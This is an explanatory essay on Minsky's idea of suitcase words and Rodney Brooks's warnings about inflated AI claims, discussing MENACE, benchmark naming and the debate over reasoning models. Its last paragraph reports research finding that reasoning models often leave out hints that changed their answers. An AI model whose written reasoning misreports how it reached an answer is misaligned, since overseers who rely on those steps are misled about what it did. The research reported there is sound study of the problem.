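# Suitcase words: Minsky's term and Brooks's warning about inflated AI claims

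## What Minsky meant by a suitcase word

A suitcase word packs several different processes or abilities under one label, so that they seem to be one thing. Marvin Minsky, who coined the term, thought that most of the words people use about their own minds are suitcase words, including "consciousness", "learning" and "memory". "Love" is another example. In *Falling in Love*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Minsky points out that people use the word for the bonds of a lifelong companionship, a patriot's allegiance to a country and a mathematician's devotion to proofs. These attachments involve different feelings, and people don't expect jealousy in all of them, but using the same word for all three can lead people to ask what love is as if it had a single answer.

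Minsky (1927–2016) was a mathematician and computer scientist who helped found the field of artificial intelligence (AI) and co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later directed that laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, used the term to warn about inflated claims for machines. Such claims now mostly concern machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data instead of following rules a person wrote. Many are about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots and agents, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Others are forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, though definitions differ. Minsky, by contrast, wanted to build machines that think, and he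 believed that the inherited vocabulary of psychology made this harder.

### Where the term comes from

*The Emotion Machine* is the usual source for the term. In *The Workings of Our Brains*, a review for Harvard's student newspaper, Kearney (2006) quoted the phrase "suitcase-like words" and gave "consciousness", "self" and "love" as the book's examples. But Minsky (1998) had already used the image eight years earlier in *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, a conversation that the website Edge dates to 26 February 1998, where he called the common words for the mind "suitcase-like jumbles of different ideas". He also applied the label to a word that doesn't name a mental process, "philosopher", because it covers both people who devise their own theories and people who lecture on past ones.

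The theory behind the suitcase image is older still and came out of engineering. Minsky (1996), in *Smart Machines*, a chapter that Edge posted from the 1995 book *The Third Culture*, recalls an attempt in the 1960s to build a robot with eyes and hands. One researcher tried to make the computer piece together an object's edges, but some edges were hidden or faint, and others belonged to surface decoration. Another tried to pick out surfaces by texture and shading, which also worked only sometimes. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert concluded that no single method of "seeing" would ever be dependable and that a machine would need several. Minsky came to think the same of the brain, which he described as a collection of makeshift solutions resting on hundreds or perhaps thousands of principles. The chapter sets out this view in full but does not use the suitcase image.

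Minsky had not always talked about consciousness this way. The science journalist John Horgan writes in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"* that when he visited Minsky in 1993, Minsky dismissed consciousness as a "trivial" issue that he had already solved, saying it was merely a type of short-term memory. In the 1998 conversation, Minsky still mentioned short-term memory, but as something that many of the processes in the suitcase use.

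By then he put the contents at "perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms" in a huge network of interactions. He argued that a thing can seem hard to explain for two opposite reasons. It may appear elementary, with no parts to analyse, as gravity did before Einstein, or it may be so much more complicated than people imagine that they can't begin to describe it. Minsky thought consciousness was complicated in this way, whereas philosophers who call it irreducible treat it as elementary. The two cases feel much alike to someone who is baffled, so bafflement alone isn't evidence for either.

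The figure of 40 or 50 is not a measurement. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Minsky spoke of about 20 different things that people do when they get into trouble, and he gave other numbers elsewhere. His argument depends only on the number being well above one.

Minsky used the term loosely. Sometimes he meant that a word covers many processes, and sometimes that it covers whatever nobody can yet explain. In a 2011 interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, he described "conscious" as the word for all the different things we don't yet understand about the mind. These are separate claims, since "digestion" covers many processes that physiologists understand quite well, and a word could also name a single process that nobody understands. The term is useful because of the first claim, that one word can cover many processes.

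### Unpacking "consciousness"

Unpacking a suitcase word means replacing it with a list of the separate processes or abilities it covers. Minsky (2005) does this with a story in *Consciousness*, the draft of the fourth chapter of *The Emotion Machine*. Joan is partway across a street, on her way to deliver a report, when she hears a sound, turns her head and sees a car coming. She decides to sprint across. Later she remembers her injured knee and wonders what her friends would have thought of her if it had failed and the car had killed her.

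It seems natural to ask how conscious Joan was of what she did. Minsky sets the question aside and lists 27 things that she did, among them:

- Reaction: she responded quickly to the sound.
- Characterization: she worked out that a car was making it.
- Attention: she picked out some things and passed over the rest.
- Imagining: she envisioned two or more possible futures.
- Decision: she chose one of several actions.
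- Recollection: she retrieved descriptions of earlier events.
- Apprehension: she was uneasy about arriving late.
- Empathy: she imagined other people's thoughts.
- Self-imaging: she made and used models of herself.

Listing the items separately makes it clear that a system could have some and lack the rest. Minsky made this point when he retold the story in Web of Stories' *Deconstructing consciousness into mechanistic processes* (2011), saying that a machine that reacts to a sound is easy to make and that nobody would call it conscious for that.

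Some entries on Minsky's list, such as "emotion", "reasoning" and "self-awareness", look like suitcase words themselves. The list also comes from reflection on an invented episode, not from experiments showing that the brain has a separate mechanism for each entry. Minsky noted elsewhere that the brain has hundreds of distinct parts and that injuries to different parts produce different symptoms. That evidence supports the view that there are many mechanisms, but not this particular way of dividing them. He seems to have been relaxed about the exact division. He called the list only the start of a much longer one, said that each item would have to be broken down further, and left readers to decide which items belong to "consciousness".

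"Memory" is another suitcase word. Minsky recalled that when he was a student, psychology books tried to explain memory with rules that resembled Newton's laws. He came to presume instead that hundreds of brain centres represent things in different ways, and that some systems hold information briefly while others store it for longer in a place suited to that kind of knowledge. On this view, people use the word "to describe, or rather to avoid describing", perhaps dozens of phenomena.

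### Why such words survive

Minsky did not want people to give up these words in daily life. In the 2005 draft, three invented speakers explain why the words are useful. A psychologist says they make communication easier, because everyone shares the same jumbled ideas and can pack them into terms that seem easy to understand. An ethicist says we need them for law and morality, since we punish or reward only "intentional" actions, meaning those that someone planned with the consequences in mind. A psychiatrist suspects that we use them to suppress questions, because if how we decide and what controls our thoughts are all one big Mystery, nobody has to take up each question separately. At the end of the chapter, Minsky makes a similar point in his own voice. He writes that the word "conscious" is almost indispensable in social and ethical talk because it keeps people from being distracted by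 what goes on inside their minds.

In the dialogue, a student asks why, if the meaning of "consciousness" keeps shifting, nobody notices this when they look inward. Minsky answers that each part of a mind has little access to what the other parts do, because each does its work internally. When one part does probe another, the probing may change the other's state and so distort the evidence.

Minsky also offers a theory of why a word like "aware" seems to name something definite. Most mental activity runs without our noticing it, but an obstacle starts processes that use recent memories, run one after another rather than in parallel, work with symbols or words, and draw on the person's models of herself. If a brain had a useful detector for moments when all four happen together, its owner might attach the word to the detector's signal, then come to believe that the signal represents a single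 thing, perhaps even the cause of the rest. This would explain how a word can feel perfectly clear to its user while standing for several things. Minsky offers no experimental support for such a detector, and he concedes that different people would list different features and that one person probably switches between lists.

### Sloman's argument, and designing instead of defining

Minsky supported his claim that the word "consciousness" should not guide research by quoting two newsgroup posts, from 1994 and 1996, by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham. Sloman argued that asking how something evolved, what its function is or which animals have it makes sense if it is one thing. But "consciousness" covers many sub-capabilities, such as kinds of perception, learning, attention control and self-monitoring, and the answers differ from one to the next.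 The question of when consciousness begins in a fetus therefore has no answer as it stands. Sloman thought that because the noun exists, people suppose there must be some "thing" behind it, like magnetism or temperature, and look for what correlates with it.

Minsky agreed completely, and concluded that researchers should try "to design—as opposed to define" machines that can do what minds do. He knew the complaint that a good argument starts by defining its terms, but replied that strict definitions can make things worse until we are sure that our ideas are right. In practice, designing meant combining methods. In *The St. Thomas Common Sense Symposium*, a report on a two-day meeting about architectures for human-level intelligence, Minsky, Singh and Sloman (2004) rejected the search for a single unified theory and proposed joining multiple ways of representing knowledge, making inferences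 and learning.

The advice is more useful for building a machine than for judging one. Someone who has to decide whether a machine has "understood" a text still needs an operational definition, which specifies the observable test for applying the word. Minsky did not always follow the advice himself. Sloman, who admired *The Emotion Machine*, complained that it applied the word "emotion" to too many different control functions.

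### How a suitcase word differs from its neighbours

Many words have more than one meaning without being suitcase words. "Bank" can mean a riverside or a business that lends money, but the two meanings are unrelated, and context nearly always shows which one is intended. The things a suitcase word refers to are harder to keep apart because they usually occur together in people. Someone who can describe a street scene can normally also remember it, worry about it and say what a friend would think of it, so a listener who hears about one of these abilities assumes the others without noticing.

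Suitcase words also differ from vague words. "Tall" has no sharp boundary, but it concerns one quantity, height, so anyone who needs precision can set a cutoff at 185 centimetres. A cutoff wouldn't make "consciousness" precise, because the word doesn't refer to a single scale.

The idea closest to a suitcase word is the "mongrel concept", a phrase the philosopher Ned Block applied to consciousness in 1995. Block argued that the word conflates several concepts, chiefly phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Block and Minsky agree that one word covers several things. But Block divides consciousness into a handful of concepts, while Minsky divides it into dozens of mechanisms, and Block keeps phenomenal consciousness as a real phenomenon in its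 own right.

Suitcase words make it easy to commit the jingle fallacy, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1904. It is the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. A researcher commits it by pooling the results of two questionnaires on "self-control" when one measures patience and the other measures tidiness. A suitcase word is a kind of word rather than an error in reasoning, so people can use one all their lives without committing the fallacy.

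### The objection from subjective experience

Block's distinction leads to the main objection to Minsky's account, which David Chalmers, another philosopher of mind, has pressed hardest. Suppose scientists explain every item on Joan's list: how she classified the sound, weighed two futures and modelled her friends' opinions. It still seems fair to ask why any of this felt like something to Joan. "Why should physical processing give rise to a rich inner life at all?" Chalmers asks, in a passage that Minsky quotes. Chalmers unpacks "consciousness" too, granting that it covers many phenomena. He thinks ordinary science can explain those that consist in doing something, such as reporting a mental state or focusing attention, but that subjective experience would still need explaining.

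Minsky had two replies. Some philosophers imagine a machine that works just like a brain but has no experience, and use it to argue that feelings must be non-physical. In 1998 Minsky said this argument "starts by assuming what it's trying to prove". To know that such a machine is logically possible, one would first have to show that no materialist theory could explain how a brain produces experience, which is the point in dispute. He proposed the name "incompetentium" for the fallacy of answering that one just can't imagine such a theory. His second reply, in the 2005 draft, was that "experience" is also a suitcase word. Chalmers treats it as plain and direct, and so expects one compact explanation. Minsky thought it rash to declare that experience cannot be derived from other ideas before anyone has a theory of each phenomenon the word covers.

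The first reply weakens the argument that experience is irreducible, because a failure of imagination is weak evidence about what is possible, and the history of science has many such failures. But it does not show that experience reduces to the items on a list. When Minsky turned to pain, he said that the changes in a person's goals and plans are themselves what "hurting" is. He asserted this conclusion without arguing for it, so the charge of assuming what one should prove applies to him too. Colours, aches and melodies may well need separate explanations, as the second reply holds, but Chalmers can accept this and still ask why each one is felt.

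The dispute is unsettled, but it affects fairly few words. Something about "consciousness" and "feeling" may remain unexplained after the words are unpacked. Hardly anyone says this of "learning", one of Brooks's main examples. Once we have explained how a system picks up a skill, how far the skill carries over to new cases and how long it lasts, no comparable mystery remains.

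## Brooks's argument, premise by premise

Minsky was concerned with how suitcase words like "consciousness" mislead people who study minds. Brooks used the term to warn a different audience, people who hear that a machine "learns" or "thinks" and have to guess what else it can do. He developed the warning in three texts between 2015 and 2017.

The earliest is a reply to the website Edge, which had asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks called "think" and "intelligence" suitcase words. People use them both for a particular thing a machine has done and for the much broader abilities of a person, and then confuse the two. Laptop chess programs had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved, but they couldn't explain why a move was good, except that it left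 the opponent with worse options, and a human could learn from them only by playing against them. Brooks also described a program that had correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. It had no model of how the parts of a baby fit together, so it could misclassify a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby.

Brooks discussed the word "learning" in an August 2017 blog essay, *Machine Learning Explained*. He traced the phrase "machine learning" to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose program got better at checkers as it played. Samuel justified the word by saying that we would call the same behaviour learning in a person or an animal. Brooks accepted this but thought the word had unintended consequences. He compared it with "fly", which we use for both birds and airline passengers, although passengers can't fly up into a tree as a bird can. "Fly" doesn't mislead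 people because they know what passengers can do, but few people know what a learning program can do.

The best-known version is *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, which Brooks posted on his blog in September 2017. *MIT Technology Review* published a shorter version that October as *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*. Suitcase words are the fourth sin. The other six are overestimating a technology in the short run and underestimating it in the long run, treating future technology as magic without limits, inferring competence from performance, expecting exponential growth to continue, imagining, as Hollywood does, a future in which only one thing has changed, and underestimating how long deployment takes.

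In the blog version, Brooks tagged each sin with the forecasts it distorts most, and he tagged suitcase words with AGI and the Singularity. By AGI he meant autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, and he complained that some people mistake all current AI for it. The Singularity is the idea that an AI will one day surpass people at AI research and, as computers get ever faster, improve itself until nobody can foresee what happens next. Words like "understand" and "write" can make both seem near. Someone who reads that programs understand code may suppose that programs will soon rewrite their own code. According to Brooks, no program in 2017 understood a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

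### The steps of the argument

Brooks did not number his steps, but the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. In people, a word like "learn" covers many different abilities.
2. In people, these abilities usually come together, so one performance is good evidence of the others.
3. A machine result is only one instance of what the word covers.
4. Press offices and headlines keep the word and drop the qualification "an instance".

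Therefore the public overestimates what machines can do and how close they are to doing more.

Brooks supports the claim that "learn" covers many abilities by pointing out that learning to use chopsticks is a very different experience from learning a tune, and that learning to write code is unlike learning your way around a city. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since two experiences can feel different and still depend on the same mechanism. But his argument requires only that it be possible to have one of these abilities without the others, so it doesn't depend on Minsky's view that the brain uses dozens of mechanisms.

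People's abilities come in clusters, and we rely on this every day. Brooks notes that if a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions, we think it worth asking them how to pay on the bus. If a clerk in a hardware store sends us to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, we ask someone else about bathroom fixtures. One reader of the blog objected that toddlers can name a thing while understanding very little about it. The reader's example was a child who correctly says "this is blue" but may stare blankly when asked what colour something else is. Brooks replied that he meant adults. This restriction barely weakens his argument, because most people presumably picture an adult when they read about a machine doing skilled work.

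Brooks based the premise that a machine result is only one instance on the systems of the time. He wrote that each new use of machine learning needed its own training data and its own learning structure, designed by people. When he visited DeepMind, the company behind the Go program AlphaGo, in 2017, he asked how the program would have coped if the organisers had enlarged the board from 19 by 19 to 29 by 29 on the day of the match. His hosts laughed and said it would have failed completely even on an 18 by 18 board. Brooks thought the human champions would have adapted.

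He also listed 22 verbs that people had applied to machines, among them "hear", "imagine", "plan", "reason" and "understand". For each verb, he wrote, research papers described "a narrow sliver" of what the word means for humans. "Beat" fits the argument less well than others on the list, because the chess computer Deep Blue did beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the ordinary sense of the word, although it lacked a chess champion's other abilities.

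Brooks offered little evidence about the press. He blamed researchers, some of whom he thought careless, and blamed their institutions' press offices more, but he did not count headlines. In the comments under his essay, a reader wrote that Google had cancelled a project because its computers had begun to communicate in ways humans could not understand. Brooks replied that the company was Facebook and that the original reports had nothing to do with reality. This one example shows that such distortion happens, but not how often it happens.

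The argument also requires that listeners fill in the missing details by imagining a person, a step the four premises leave out. Brooks says explicitly that people who hear about machine learning in some new field "use as a mental model the way in which a person would learn" it. If listeners didn't do this, a headline without "an instance" would be vague but not misleading.

### The Frisbee photograph

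In 2015 Brooks treated suitcase words and the confusion of performance with competence as one mistake, but by 2017 he treated them as two. Performance is what a system is observed to do on a particular task, and competence is the wider set of abilities that a person who can do that task would normally have.

Brooks illustrates the difference between performance and competence with a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who describes it correctly can also say what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far someone can throw one, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old could play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the same description but could not answer any questions.

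People can make this mistake without a suitcase word. Someone who sees the label appear under the photograph may assume that the system knows what a Frisbee is, even if nobody has used a word like "recognise" or "understand". A suitcase word can mislead people who haven't seen the system perform at all. A headline that computers now understand photographs leaves out the task, and the word "understand" alone suggests a whole set of abilities. The two mistakes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Replacing the headline with "a program matched short descriptions to photographs" would correct the impression created by "understand", but readers could still assume that anything able to describe a Frisbee game must know what a Frisbee is.

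### MENACE, the matchbox machine

Brooks's most detailed example is a machine simple enough to follow completely. In 1960 Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker who was then teaching surgical science at the University of Edinburgh, wanted to build a program that learned. He could not easily get time on a computer, so he used matchboxes instead. His Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, or MENACE, plays tic-tac-toe and always moves first.

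Each box stands for a position that MENACE can face on one of its first four turns, since only one square is left on the fifth. There are 2,201 such positions, but Michie treated rotations and mirror images as the same, which reduces the number to 304 by Brooks's count. The boxes contain coloured beads, and each colour stands for a square. A human operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead without looking and plays the square it stands for. The probability of a move is therefore the number of beads of its colour divided by the number of beads in the box. Only these bead counts, 1,087 in all, change as MENACE learns.

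After a loss, the operator removes the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. The box for the opening move starts with 12 beads, four each for a corner, an edge and the centre, so each has a one in three probability. If MENACE opens in a corner and wins, the box has 7 corner beads out of 15, and the probability of a corner opening rises to 47%. If it loses, 3 corner beads out of 11 remain, and the probability falls to 27%. A box for the fourth turn starts with only one bead of each colour, so a single loss can permanently rule out a move there.

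Brooks simulated MENACE on a computer. He had it play 4,000 games against a player who moved at random, then started afresh with a perfect player, and again with one who played perfectly except for a random move a quarter of the time. After each round of practice he stopped the learning and tested MENACE against all three. The table gives typical percentages of wins, draws and losses, rounded. Its last row is for a player that doesn't learn but completes three in a row if it can, otherwise blocks the opponent from doing so, and otherwise moves at random.

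| Player moving first | Against the random player | Against the perfect player | Against the 25% error player |
|---|---|---|---|
| MENACE, no practice | 59 / 13 / 28 | 0 / 24 / 76 | 27 / 19 / 53 |
| MENACE after practice with the random player | 86 / 8 / 6 | 0 / 28 / 72 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| MENACE after practice with the perfect player | 71 / 15 / 14 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 38 / 48 / 14 |
| MENACE after practice with the 25% error player | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0 / 99 / 1 | 56 / 42 / 2 |
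| Random play plus two rules | 86 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 82 / 18 | 51 / 37 / 13 |

After 4,000 games against the random player, MENACE beats that player 86% of the time, up from 59%. But it loses 72% of its games against the perfect player, only slightly less than the 76% it lost with no practice. This result varied more than any other in the table, and in some runs practice made MENACE much worse against the perfect player. A player following the two rules, which a child can learn in a minute, draws 82% of its games against the same opponent.

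Matchboxes can learn the game well. When MENACE practised against the perfect player, it usually learned to draw every time in about 200 games. After practising against the player who makes occasional mistakes, it did better than the two rules against all three opponents. So the 72% reflects the opponent it practised with and is not the limit of what the method can achieve.

MENACE learned in the sense that its results improved with experience and the improvement lasted. It also adapted to its opponent's style of play. That meets Samuel's standard. But it had no concept of three in a row, which is the first thing a child learns about the game. Each box was separate, so what MENACE learned about completing a diagonal did not help it complete a row. It also did not learn what a game was, or that it was playing one, because its human opponent started each game, kept track of the board and decided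 who had won. Brooks allows that some human learning, such as adjusting our stance to keep our balance, may be more like this. A headline saying that matchboxes had learned to play tic-tac-toe would be true, but a reader who pictured a child learning the game would misunderstand most of what had happened.

### Do listeners really picture a person?

Experiments partly support the unstated step. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how another person or an AI system had done on the same questions. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to outscore them by 3.0 points out of 12, but another person to outscore them by only 0.8. The people and the AI systems actually had similar scores on each topic. Even so, participants who saw the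 real results after each round expected an AI's abilities to be more closely correlated across topics than a person's.

This differs slightly from what Brooks described. Participants expected the AI's abilities to be even more closely linked than a person's, rather than simply treating the AI as a person. This expectation can also lead people to underestimate a system, because they may miss how well it does in its strongest areas. The study covered only trivia and the language models available in January 2023.

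Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people revised their expectations of a language model after seeing it answer one question. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. The researchers used these data to predict how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight models. For a user willing to rely on a model when it seemed more likely than not to be right, GPT-4 matched expectations best. For a user who demanded 99% confidence, it matched them worst because people became overconfident about it, although the eight models' scores were close together.

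The effect may depend on how much people already know about AI. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports no significant difference in how much people relied on an AI tool when it failed at easy tasks rather than hard ones. An exploratory analysis found a difference mainly among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. All three studies concern what people infer from a machine's answers or scores, so they bear more directly on performance and competence than on suitcase words.

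### What the argument leaves open

Even if every premise is true, the argument identifies a bias in listeners, not how far machines are from AGI. If a reader expects AGI within five years because of a headline that computers can now reason, Brooks has given that reader a good reason to distrust the headline but no better estimate. AGI could still arrive in five years for other reasons. In 2015 Brooks compared the mistake to seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives will arrive soon. The comparison assumes that current AI is the wrong kind of technology for reaching AGI, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. His later predictions, which included specific dates, also need support from outside this argument.

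The premise that abilities occur together is about people, and it can fail for machines. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes language models that have surpassed people at advanced mathematics but sometimes fail elementary-school problems. Someone who reasons about such a model as if it were a person will expect too much of it after seeing only the advanced work, or too little after seeing only the elementary failures.

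Sceptics can make this second mistake too. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brooks wrote that "LLMs cannot reason at all", because they do not do what humans do when we say that humans reason. In a later passage, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype*, he added that people who use language fluently can usually reason, whereas LLMs only predict likely next words. His warning is fair in that fluency alone does not prove an ability to reason. But if "reason" covers many abilities, as its place among the 22 verbs implies, then denying that LLMs reason is as unclear as asserting it. Either claim has to be broken down into abilities that somebody can test.

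The claim that a machine result is only one instance of what the word covers has to be checked again for each new system. Brooks was describing image labellers that could not answer questions and game programs that could not cope with a different board. Months later, a reader of his essay pointed out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, starting from only the rules. The reader asked whether a small change of rules still mattered if a program could learn a whole game that quickly. Brooks answered that such systems were still not learning anything like what a human learns. He may be right, but his original point was that AlphaGo could not adapt to a change of rules, and the ability to retrain in a day at least partly overcomes that limitation.

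## The charge against AI research and product claims

Brooks put most of the blame for misleading words on press offices and headlines. Other critics blame researchers for the names they give to their programs, methods and tests. This complaint is older than the term "suitcase word".

### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers give each part of a program a memorable name, or mnemonic. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) objected to names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A computer runs a piece of code the same way whatever it is called, so the name UNDERSTAND is no evidence of understanding. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics because they describe the human ability that the programmer hopes the program has. A researcher who uses one "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the program's main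 loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

Some programs of the time stored the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two symbols, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, quotes McDermott's test, which is to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. The program then records that happiness is a G1073, which "looks much more dubious". If we also rename HAPPINESS, nothing in the program is visibly connected with happiness.

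The test can show that evidence for an ability is missing, but not that the program lacks the ability. If a programmer renames a part called SORT, anyone can still check whether it sorts by giving it a jumbled list. In 1976 nobody had an equally clear check for UNDERSTAND, so people who saw the program had little evidence beyond the name.

### Three ways that technical language misleads

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, cited McDermott's critique and described three misuses of language in machine learning papers:

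- Suggestive definitions give a new technical term an everyday meaning that nobody has argued for. Researchers have named techniques "curiosity" and "fear", and parts of models "thought vectors".
- Overloaded terms have an exact technical meaning that researchers then stretch. "Deconvolution" means reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but many papers on neural networks use it for a different operation.
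- Suitcase words, in Minsky's sense, cover several meanings at once.

"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", a 2018 paper by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, calls "interpretability" a suitcase word. Researchers have no agreed definition of it and use it for unrelated methods and aims, so two papers that seem to disagree about it may be discussing different things.

Their other example, "generalization", leads more directly to inflated claims. In the technical sense, a model generalizes if it does well on unseen examples from the same source as its training data. In the everyday sense, it should also cope with a different population or conditions outside the laboratory. A model trained on scans from one hospital might do well on new scans from that hospital but badly on scans from another. Lipton and Steinhardt warned that confusing the two senses makes people overestimate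 current systems. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a more ambitious sense, in which researchers hope for an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do.

Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples by hand, including some from their own work, and said they were only speculating that such habits were becoming more common. They also conceded that suitcase words can be useful in common speech and as aspirations. "Artificial intelligence", for example, may be a good name for a university department. They objected to using these words in technical arguments.

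The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal that Minsky helped to write for a 1956 summer workshop, and Bender argues that it was a marketing term from the start. It now covers protein-structure prediction, chess programs, face matching and chatbots, which makes separate systems look like one flexible technology. This is a fair objection to treating a success in protein science as evidence about chatbots, but it is weaker for LLMs, because a single model can now translate, write code and answer questions about photographs.

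### Benchmarks and products named after skills

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended McDermott's complaint to benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. Many are named for the skill their makers hope to test, such as the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset and the General Language Understanding Evaluation. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people on these tests, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell replied that the tests covered only limited versions of reading and that programs could often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

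Lipton and Steinhardt had given the example of a "reading comprehension" test based on news passages. Researchers who examined it found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required more than one. The remaining 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. A high score on that test is evidence that a system can find the right sentence, but hardly that it can follow an argument through an article.

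Companies use the same vocabulary to sell products. Mitchell quotes IBM's claim that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, three philosophers and AI researchers, argue that words like "hallucination" and "agent" combine a narrow technical meaning with a broader human one, and that people can exploit this ambiguity (abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*, 2026). A company, for example, can benefit from the broad meaning and fall back on the narrow one when somebody objects.

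### What "reasoning" covers in a language model

"Reasoning" has become the name of a kind of product. A reasoning model is an LLM that its developers have trained to write out intermediate steps, often called its "thinking", before it answers. Someone who hears the name might expect three things:

- The model gives correct answers to new problems.
- The steps it writes really produce the answer.
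- It remains reliable when somebody makes a problem longer or rewords it.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple mainly tested whether models stay reliable as problems grow. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the basic rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping checkers and stacking blocks.

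The team compared the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary counterparts that don't write long intermediate steps. They took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi nearly every time, but the reasoning models' performance began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

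Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The researchers concluded that reasoning models had not developed problem-solving abilities that carried over to harder puzzles.

#### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that Apple had made a serious mistake by counting failures on impossible puzzles against the models. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Lawsen also objected that long answers run into output limits. At about ten tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) per move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds Apple's limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked models for a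 short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate.

Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible crossings and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The output limit doesn't explain the remaining failures, because an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Writing a program is also a different ability from carrying out its instructions, and the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi probably appears many times in the training data.

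Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to avoid very long answers, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. In River Crossing they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four. Four or five pairs with a boat that holds three were much harder. This shows that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, but not that the model can handle every large problem, because a boat that holds four makes the puzzle easy at any size.

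A sudden collapse can also result from a small, steady error rate. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will solve five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8% and ten disks in fewer than one attempt in 10,000. This can't fully explain Apple's results, because at that rate a model would complete an 11-move River Crossing about 90% of the time. But a model that scores zero on a long puzzle may still have considerable skill at each step.

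Later systems managed much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of a simple controlled task, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system built from many LLM calls solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the task into single moves and caught errors by voting among repeated calls, so the reliability came from the whole system, not a single model working alone. The paper leaves the question of whether LLMs really "reason" to philosophers.

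#### Written steps and new proofs

Writing out steps does help models reach correct answers. The reasoning models Apple tested did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that DeepSeek-V3 could not carry out four steps without writing out intermediate work, while its reasoning version managed more than 100. But useful steps can be a misleading account of how the model got its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

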